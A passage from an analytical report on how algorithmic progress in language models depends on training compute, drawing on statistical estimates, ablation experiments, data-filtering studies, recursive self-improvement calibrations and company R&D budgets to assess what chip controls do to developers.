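The direction of the error depends on whether know-how and chips are complements in demand. If a good technique makes further chips worth buying, the biggest spenders will tend to have the best techniques, and the usual estimates are too low. If scarcity pushes engineers to find better techniques, as Brookings argued about DeepSeek, developers with fewer chips will tend to have the best techniques, and the estimates are too high. The estimated yearly rates therefore cannot settle the dispute between the two camps, because interpreting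 them correctly requires knowing which camp is right.

A related problem is that budgets for notable models have grown roughly fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues argue from their own training runs that this growth, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and never improved their methods again. According to the sceptical essay, if the Transformer's advantage over the previous design grows with scale, Ho's 2024 method would still show software progress every year, simply because the runs were getting bigger.

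The 2024 data cannot show whether large developers gained more from better techniques than small ones. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their equation in which the exponents could differ or change over time, so that the gain from better techniques would depend on the scale of training. Their chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in models not used to fit it, and the alternatives explained 88% to 91%, which is too close to tell which is right.

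If the line does tilt, the definition of the multiplier also becomes ambiguous. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes how much less compute new techniques need to match old performance from how much more compute old techniques need to match new performance. If a technique saves a factor of 4 on a small run and 8 on a large one, the first measure gives 4 and the second gives 8. The first matters to a small developer trying to reproduce last year's model, and the second to a leader trying to train the next one.

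### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ describe substitution between research compute and research staff, so they do not directly measure whether a finished technique replaces chips in training. But σ matters to a developer with few chips and many good engineers, because it determines whether that developer can keep up in inventing techniques.

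The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the date ranges in the paper add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the amount of research it wants to do. In that case:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

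A regression that allows each company its own constant gives a best-fit σ of 2.58. At that value, doubling the wage relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee about sixfold. If σ were zero, the ratio would not change, because the company would need a fixed amount of compute for each researcher.

The second regression replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows. The equation becomes:

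ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + a constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that experiments and staff are nearly perfect complements.

The two results disagree because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies were shifting their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as happens when two inputs are substitutes. But frontier models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as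 happens when they cannot do without it.

Under the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute could match the rival's research output with about 2.5 times as many researchers if σ is 2.58, but no number of researchers would be enough if σ is zero.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio matters little if it is the same throughout, because the constant absorbs it. A ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that each company's number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this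 estimate could be "badly wrong".

The assumption also fits poorly with the result. If experiments and staff were perfect complements, a laboratory whose number of experiments never changed would have no reason to hire. Yet in Whitfill and Wu's own data, staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024.

The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. All four companies faced similar trends in chip prices while scaling up their models, so the effect of prices is hard to isolate. The first specification uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that researchers can freely replace compute, but it does not show how strict the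 limit is.

### Calibrations from 2026

Two papers from September 2026 use these estimates to ask whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to a product of three numbers. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to techniques > 1

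Returns to research are the growth rate of techniques divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be 3× a year, so the ratio is 1. They get the last number, 6.5, from Epoch AI's data on compute and capability. It means that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number must then be at least 0.15, which is the threshold of 15% per index point mentioned earlier. The 9% they compare it with comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and a 9% gain per point compounds to about four times over 16 points.

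The 15% threshold depends heavily on the 2024 estimate of software progress, 3× a year. The table puts other rates into the same formula and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Software progress per year | Returns to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13× (if the largest correction is right) | 0.11 | 138% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% |

With Ho's 10×, the estimated 9% would already be above the threshold, but this does not mean that the acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers overstated their gains. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey they cite, would be only 4.4% per point. Research effort is also probably growing faster than 3× a year now, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance rose 100-fold in six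 months. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating how research responds to capability by multiplying the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI systems by a measure of how far a better model can substitute for more copies of a weaker one. They put this measure at 0.15 to 0.3, based on 2023 work that they consider out of date. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its R&D budget on running AI systems to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

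Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more open to rapid acceleration. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use estimates of the returns to research from three areas of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use 1. The ranges are wide, and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. They assume that AI does all the research and that neither compute nor data limits progress. If software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months (the 6× a year in the first table), progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. Starting from 3× a year, this would take about 29 months.

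Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether compute would be a bottleneck. They take Whitfill and Wu's second result to mean that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow along with frontier training runs, but they do not know whether experiments must grow. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and more research might improve those predictions.

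Chan and colleagues also identify a bias in the estimated returns to research. Compute and software grew together throughout the period that the estimates cover, so some of the apparent return may have come from larger training runs, or from techniques that helped only because the runs were larger. In that case, returns would fall below the historical estimates if compute stopped growing. The paper also lists possible errors that would make the estimates too low, including that most of them miss gains made after pretraining.

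For a developer short of chips, the remaining uncertainty is whether researchers would have found different techniques if compute had been scarce, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues raise in an appendix. Perhaps the techniques of the past decade work best at large scale because developers were expanding their compute and had reason to look for techniques that rewarded it. Researchers facing a lasting shortage might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. This is a more careful version of the Brookings argument and, if correct, would weaken any forecast that extends past trends to a developer under chip controls. It remains a conjecture because the leading models in these datasets come from developers whose budgets were growing quickly.

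## What controlled training experiments show

Researchers who fit statistical models to past results have to infer which gains came from better techniques and which from bigger budgets, but experimenters can hold the budget fixed and change only the technique. In the standard method, called ablation, they train a model with every technique in place, remove one, train again from scratch, and compare the results.

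The experimenter picks a target, usually a level of next-word error (the "loss"), and measures how much compute each version needs to reach it. The ratio between these amounts is the compute multiplier. A careful comparison takes many runs, because the experimenter has to tune the settings for each version separately. Academic groups can afford this only for models far smaller than the ones companies release, so how well their results apply to frontier models depends on how the gains change with model size.

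### Small gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) to an earlier point in each layer. AdamW, a newer method of adjusting the weights, gave 1.67× over the older one. Rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment made a difference of less than 5%.

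If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Four of the changes made since 2017 should together have given a 3.55× gain, but when the team reversed all four at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. The team also compared a modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute, but the measured figure was 7.9.

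The team's explanation is that builders choose the parts of a model to suit one another, so removing a part from a modern design does more harm than lacking it did to an older design built without it. Multiplying the published gains of a laboratory's techniques will therefore overestimate its know-how. The measurements are also rough. When the team read the gains off individual runs instead of fitted lines, the four changes gave 2.7× rather than 1.33×, and the whole step from the LSTM gave 5.9× rather than 7.9×.

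Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested techniques on scaled-down copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, to see which gains depend on scale. They trained each copy for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what a full-size run needs to finish learning. Their target was the unmodified model's final loss.

Sanderson's team expected layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to help models of any size. They expected the other two techniques, sparse attention and multi-query attention, to help only large models. Both change attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates each word to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention shares stored data between parts of the network, which mostly saves memory during inference.

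| Technique | Multiplier at 50 million weights | Multiplier at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The bottom two rows fit the prediction that some techniques harm small models and improve as models grow, although neither technique had become useful by 110 million weights. The reported numbers are also odd, because in the larger model both techniques ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, which under the team's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

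The top rows fit the prediction less well. The combined gain of the three supposedly scale-invariant techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the decline continued, these techniques would help small developers more than large ones, but two model sizes and unfinished runs aren't enough to establish a trend.

The multiplier does not capture every saving in chip time. FlashAttention reorganises the calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, but it does not reduce the number of operations, so its multiplier is about 1. It still cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. For a developer short of chips, that saving is worth as much as cutting the number of operations by a third.

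### Where the lines diverge

Gundlach and colleagues then trained whole families of models: modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers without the post-2017 changes, and LSTMs, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. For each family they fitted the equation:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated irreducible error (c₀ in the earlier equation), and a larger α means the rest of the error falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of a modern Transformer's reducible error and about 14% of an LSTM's.

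Because the Transformer's line is steeper, its advantage grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach the harder target of 4.4. By contrast, the modern and retro lines are nearly parallel. Their slopes imply that the value of all post-2017 changes grows by only about a tenth each time compute grows tenfold.

These slopes give a measured version of the earlier example, in which effective compute grew as K^1.25. If effective compute means the compute an LSTM would need to match a model's performance, it grows as K^1.39 (0.093 divided by 0.067) for developers who use Transformers. A tenfold lead in chips gave a tenfold lead in effective compute when everyone trained LSTMs, and a lead of about 24 times when everyone switched to Transformers, even though the Transformer was a published idea.

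The benefit of a second change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data, also depends on scale. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's recipe wastes by assuming the Chinchilla equation is correct, without training models to compare the two recipes. They found that it wastes little at about 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

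### The extrapolation to 2023 budgets

The team extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the compute trend for notable models in 2023, though that year's largest runs used more. At that size, switching from the LSTM to a Transformer trained with Kaplan's recipe gives a gain of 352×, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7×, and all the scale-invariant changes together give 2.6×. Multiplied together, these come to 3,360× (the individual factors are rounded).

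Because the gains multiply, the team measures each one's share in logarithms. A gain of 3,360× is about 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for about 10.4 of them, or 88%. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate for the same period is 22,000×, which is 6.5 times as large. Gundlach's team suggests that better data, many smaller techniques or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

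LSTM runs reached only about 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates the measured trend across five more orders of magnitude. The team tested how the total gain changes if the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The total ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the loss at 10^16 FLOP is held to its measured value, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if it isn't. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in every case, so the finding about shares is much more robust than the total. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the study gave over 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. The current slopes would give less than 7,000× at that scale.

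In his review for Epoch AI, Ho adds that the effect of scale might itself change with scale, so a line that is straight between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP could bend later. Independent estimates give some support to the first part of the extension. At 2017 compute budgets, the fitted lines give the Transformer a 77× advantage. Ho's 2024 statistical study estimated 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues derived 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. Nobody has trained LSTMs at 2023 budgets to check the rest.

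The other weak point is that the team may have trained the LSTMs less well than the Transformers. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs. To limit this problem, they searched for the best learning rate separately for each design, and checked that one layer worked better than two. They also removed dropout, a technique against overfitting that earlier LSTM recipes included. This lowered the loss of one test model from 6.5 to 5.9, which suggests that other settings might matter as much. The team notes that SGD, the older method of adjusting weights, long looked much worse than its successor for Transformers, until researchers found settings that almost closed the gap.

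A better-tuned LSTM would shrink the Transformer's advantage. Tuning might also steepen the LSTM's line, which would matter more at large scale. For the advantage not to depend on scale, the LSTM's exponent would have to rise by more than a third. This seems unlikely, especially since an earlier speech recognition study also found a steeper line for Transformers.

The estimate may also be too low because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word, as a scale-invariant gain of 2×, based on other papers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One gives 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. These figures differ a good deal, but if either is right, scale-dependent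 techniques account for more than 88% of the total.

### The same models against two baselines

Suppose a company releases a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, keeping the design the same and multiplying the budget by 4.1, the trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms improve by 63% a year measured against an LSTM, and by 0% measured against an ordinary Transformer.

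The first figure follows from the fitted slopes. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as a power of its compute, and at the measured slopes, a budget 4.1 times larger raises that advantage by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at the assumed 2× at every budget. The starting value of 100 in the table is invented.

| Year | Budget | Multiplier against the LSTM | Multiplier against an ordinary Transformer |
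|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 266 | 2 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 433 | 2 |

As in the earlier case of developers who never improved on the Transformer, the 63% comes entirely from bigger runs. Both columns are correct. The first shows how much worse off the company would be if it had to go back to LSTMs, and the second shows whether its know-how is improving. If its budget stopped growing, the progress in the first column would stop too.

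The same caution applies to the 24-fold lead. The developer with ten times the chips is 24 times ahead in LSTM-equivalent compute and 10 times ahead in Transformer compute, but the difference between the two models' losses is the same either way. The Transformer did make a tenfold lead worth more, because the leader's reducible error is now 19% lower than the rival's instead of 14%. But that increase came once, from the change in design, and does not keep growing while both developers use Transformers and the ratio of their chips stays the same.

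For two developers competing today, the move from the LSTM to the transformer is mainly a precedent. The scale dependence that matters to them is in techniques that one of them lacks or that no one has discovered yet. A single design change in a decade is a small sample for predicting how much those techniques will depend on scale.

### Two policy lessons from compatible results

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving. They also conclude that governments need ways to anticipate and perhaps guide algorithmic research. Gundlach and colleagues stress that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

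The experiments themselves agree fairly well. Both groups find single-digit gains from the techniques they could test in small models, and both think the largest gains came from scale-dependent changes. Sanderson's team expects controls to slow the most advanced work, since developers need large runs to validate and refine those changes.

Sanderson's and Gundlach's teams ask different questions. Sanderson's team asks whether any progress would continue if compute stopped growing, so a gain of 1.8× or 3.5× is enough to answer yes. Gundlach's team asks how much of the past decade's progress would have happened without growth in compute. They estimate that a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20× in efficiency, less than the 32× that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would bring over ten years. That is about 1.3× a year, compared with 2.1× for a developer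 whose compute budgets followed the trend.

If chip controls are meant to keep a rival from ever reaching a particular ability, gains of even 1.3× a year will eventually defeat them, and Sanderson's lesson applies. If they are meant to keep the rival behind, their success depends on whether the leader gains faster. Gundlach's results suggest it does when scale-dependent techniques appear and its budget keeps growing. Neither rate is a forecast for a real company under controls, since serious developers train at scales millions of times larger than 10^16 FLOP.

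### Better data

Neither study varied the training data, although Gundlach and colleagues allow for a gain of up to 3× from data. Models trained on different data are harder to compare because the loss depends on the text as well as the model. An experiment from September 2026 avoided this problem by comparing scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets may matter more.

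The experimenters picked one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, came from a far larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data was worth 12.0× and the change in recipe 3.7×.

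Here too the gains overlap. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 saved 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains from data (12.0×) and recipes (3.7×) would give 44×. The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the multipliers do not combine that way. They also warn that 3.7× understates what recipes contribute. Much of the work on model design was meant to keep training stable and affordable as runs grew, and a technique that makes a large run possible shows no gain in a small one. Such a technique is a strong complement to chips, in the theory section's terms, because extra chips would be of little use without it.

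Among the kinds of data know-how, filtering has the best evidence on how its value changes with scale, and that value appears to shrink as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained by a team that included Apple researchers. The team scored web documents by their similarity to questions from standard tests and trained on the top tenth. Between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, this reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered text and 1.8 to 2.8 compared with strong existing filters. The best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10^20 FLOP to the top 30% at 10^23, which is somewhat beyond the largest runs.

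These multipliers depend heavily on the choice of test. The saving over unfiltered text was 10.4× on one set of easy science questions and 1.8× on a test of common-sense reasoning. On 39 other tests, the models trained on the targeted text came third, behind models trained with more general filters. Part of the apparent compute multiplier therefore came from choosing what the model should be good at.

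In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter its training data at all. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of increasing size repeatedly on the full sample and on each filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, always did better with most of the filters. For models with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered text gave the best results if training went on long enough. Even extra documents with their words in random order eventually helped the larger models.

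With samples of up to 10 billion tokens, the crossover required more compute as the amount of text grew. Mohri and colleagues project that for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text from one widely used filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known pretraining runs, which they estimate at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The exact figure is very uncertain because the archive is 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample. They also did not test mixture-of-experts models or training after pretraining.

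Filtering helps developers with few chips because its multiplier is largest at small budgets, and it should remain worth using at any budget they are likely to reach. It is the clearest example in these experiments of know-how that helps smaller developers more than larger ones, whereas the Transformer helps larger developers more. The leader also benefits from filtering, but gradually less, and eventually needs additional text more than cleaner text.

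How far this carries over to the newest models is uncertain. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho argues that better data explains recent progress more easily than scale-dependent techniques do, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The data he means includes text written by other models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The three data experiments tested filters on web text, so they provide little evidence about either.

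### The missing experiment on reinforcement learning

Neither Gundlach's nor Sanderson's team studied reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent improvement in AI systems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute, but were much more expensive to run.

There are reasons to expect the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale. A model learns from its successes, so it must succeed occasionally. A small model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 rollouts to produce one success, while a larger model that succeeds once in ten needs about ten. Forethought reports that small models trained this way stop improving much earlier than large ones, and thinks the technique likely depends on scale. Ho thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would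 probably have been a waste of time. Writing for Epoch AI, he also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve as well as its height.

This evidence is indirect. As of August 2026, Forethought knew of no work that measured how the multiplier of reinforcement learning changes with compute, and gave two reasons why this is hard to measure. The method's main value may be in preparing a model for unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed test. It is also applied after the developer has made many choices about data and pretraining, any of which could change the result.

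The answer could support either side. If reinforcement learning works much better on a large pretrained model, a developer with few chips starts at a disadvantage. But that developer can build on a strong model whose weights someone else has published, and Amodei's account of early 2025 suggests that early spending on a new method brings large gains at low cost. An experiment could separate the effect of model size from that of reinforcement-learning spending by applying one recipe, at several budgets, to pretrained models of different sizes. The largest models would need to be close to the frontier, so most groups that publish their results could not run it.

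## How much compute it takes to invent an efficiency technique

Few groups have enough compute to run the missing experiment on reinforcement learning, but some of the most valuable techniques came from research that used very little. The Google team that introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained every model in its paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The largest known pretraining runs use more than ten million times as much compute and still rely on the same basic design.

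Developers spend compute to discover a technique, to confirm that it works at the size they need, and to use it in a full training run. The compute multiplier describes only the last of these. If discovery and confirmation take little compute, a developer with few chips can keep improving its techniques, and chip controls limit only the size of its training runs. But if confirmation takes experiments close to the size of a frontier run, the controls also limit its know-how.

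### Barnett's catalogue

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining techniques found in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or both. Meta and DeepSeek published detailed accounts of their training, so Barnett could list techniques that developers used instead of picking famous papers.

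For each technique, Barnett estimated total operations and hardware capacity from the paper that introduced it. Total operations are the FLOP used for every model in the paper, including the ablations. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the researchers' chips, in trillions of FLOP per second (about 1,000 for an H100).

The two measures can differ greatly. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Researchers can check such a technique in a few training steps, but they may need a large cluster to do it. ZeRO, for example, spreads the contents of memory across many chips during training.

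| Technique | Year | Operations used to develop it (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling recipe | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not stated |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | Not stated |

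Among techniques that took a significant number of operations to invent, the number required grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The capacity of the hardware researchers used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then found that a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, and so would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

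If the trends continue, the median technique in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. At a quarter of their theoretical speed, those chips would take about seven weeks to do this. Barnett thinks caps at this level might slow progress, although they would be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Whitfill and Wu's stricter estimate of σ rests on the disputed assumption that experiments must grow in step with frontier runs. Budgets for notable models grew roughly fourfold a year, faster than the typical published experiment did. This is evidence against that assumption, unless the papers leave out the largest experiments.

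### What the count leaves out

The one-half figure averages over a decade in which experiments became much larger. Barnett dates eight techniques to 2024, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, tens of times the compute used to train GPT-2. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed most of the early techniques but at most one from 2024.

The two caps rule out different techniques. ZeRO, for example, stays under the cap on operations but exceeds the one on hardware. A developer short of chips faces both limits, and only 11 to 14 of the 36 techniques pass both, depending on how one treats borderline cases and missing figures. The hardware test may be too generous, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 techniques. The other 13 include ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP, so the test omits most of the research that used the most compute.

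Weighting techniques by how much each one is worth, instead of counting them equally, would help Barnett's case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from the LSTM to the Transformer supplied about 72% of the efficiency gain they measured (in doublings), and the Chinchilla recipe about 16%. The Transformer passes both tests easily, while Chinchilla fails the one on operations, so a tight cap would have allowed the most valuable technique and blocked the second most valuable. But because one invention accounts for most of the gain, these figures are weak evidence of how much compute the next important one will need.

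Papers also usually omit failed ideas, early trials and the earlier research a technique builds on, so Barnett treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The compute they needed could be lower than these figures, because a team with few chips would run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. Such a team might also look for different techniques that take less compute to develop and suit smaller models, which is a version of the Brookings argument about scarcity.

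The catalogue has the least information about confirmation, because Barnett estimated the compute in the paper that introduced each technique, and only some of those papers include large tests. However, two techniques appear twice, which allows a comparison between the first developer's compute and a second's. OpenAI researchers used 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP in 2022 to develop fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. DeepSeek used 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP when it tested the idea for its own models two years later. For multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several words ahead, Meta's researchers used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek used 1.74 × 10^23. For both techniques, DeepSeek's experiments took the same order of magnitude of compute as the original work, even though the technique had already been published.

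### Gains that disappear at scale

Developers confirm techniques at larger scale because small experiments can give the wrong answer. For example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Kaplan's 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and data causes serious waste only in large runs, so a team limited to small ones would have had little reason to doubt it. Small tests can also make a useful technique look bad, as may have happened with sparse attention in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

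Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining for GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in early 2025, discussed the work with colleagues in a recorded conversation. Work began about a year before the training run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a team member as saying that they did "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs to test new techniques before the final one. The team started from GPT-4's design, which it knew to be stable, and added one change at a time to see whether each still helped as the runs grew.

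That description of the method comes from a summary by Timewell, which also reports that promising results from small experiments often disappear or reverse at large scale. Timewell's wording is a paraphrase. The quotations in Deciphr AI's notes are milder and describe the team's surprise at how different parts of its work scaled. These accounts show that the problem is serious enough to justify a year of expensive tests, but not how common it is, because none of them gives the number of ideas that failed.

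On the other side, a speaker in the same conversation says that research up to GPT-4 took place in a "compute-constrained environment", and that from GPT-4.5 onwards some of it was limited more by data. If so, extra chips for pretraining experiments were becoming less valuable to OpenAI. The remark covers only one company's pretraining, not reinforcement learning, which has since taken a growing share of compute.

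Some techniques found with little compute also work at large scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a public contest to match GPT-2's performance in the shortest possible training time. In October 2024 a contestant introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights, and cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers have since used Muon to train models with hundreds of billions of weights, and in one case a trillion. Two of these developers, the makers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, are Chinese companies with far fewer chips than OpenAI. The contestant needed very little compute to find the technique, and the companies that wanted to use it supplied the compute to test it at scale.

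### What companies spend on experiments

Company budgets show the full cost of research better than papers do. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. Epoch AI includes de-risking runs in the remaining $4.5 billion.

The operations in Barnett's whole catalogue add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $2 million to $8 million at the rental prices and chip speeds that Denain and Wu assume. Much of OpenAI's $4.5 billion went to other work, but even if only a tenth went to finding and confirming techniques, that would be more than fifty times the cost of the catalogue.

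This gap may exist because the published figures miss most of the real cost, since failures and large confirmation runs are expensive. Or rich companies may run many experiments that add little and that a poorer rival could skip. Spending by the smaller Chinese companies offers some support for the second explanation. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Either budget would pay for several dozen projects of the size Barnett forecasts for the median technique in 2028.

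These companies may also have saved money by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu reason that a follower that knows which ideas worked can skip much of the exploration, and should therefore put a larger share of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's share, 23%, fits this prediction, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's 10%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. If followers do save money this way, a leader that keeps its results secret makes them spend more on exploration.

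The size of the final training run has also become a poor guide to how much compute research takes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall than to develop GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, compared with at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. The filing does not separate experiments from final training runs. According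 to the filing, customers want more compute than the company has, so any chip it uses for research could have earned revenue instead.

### Research by AI agents

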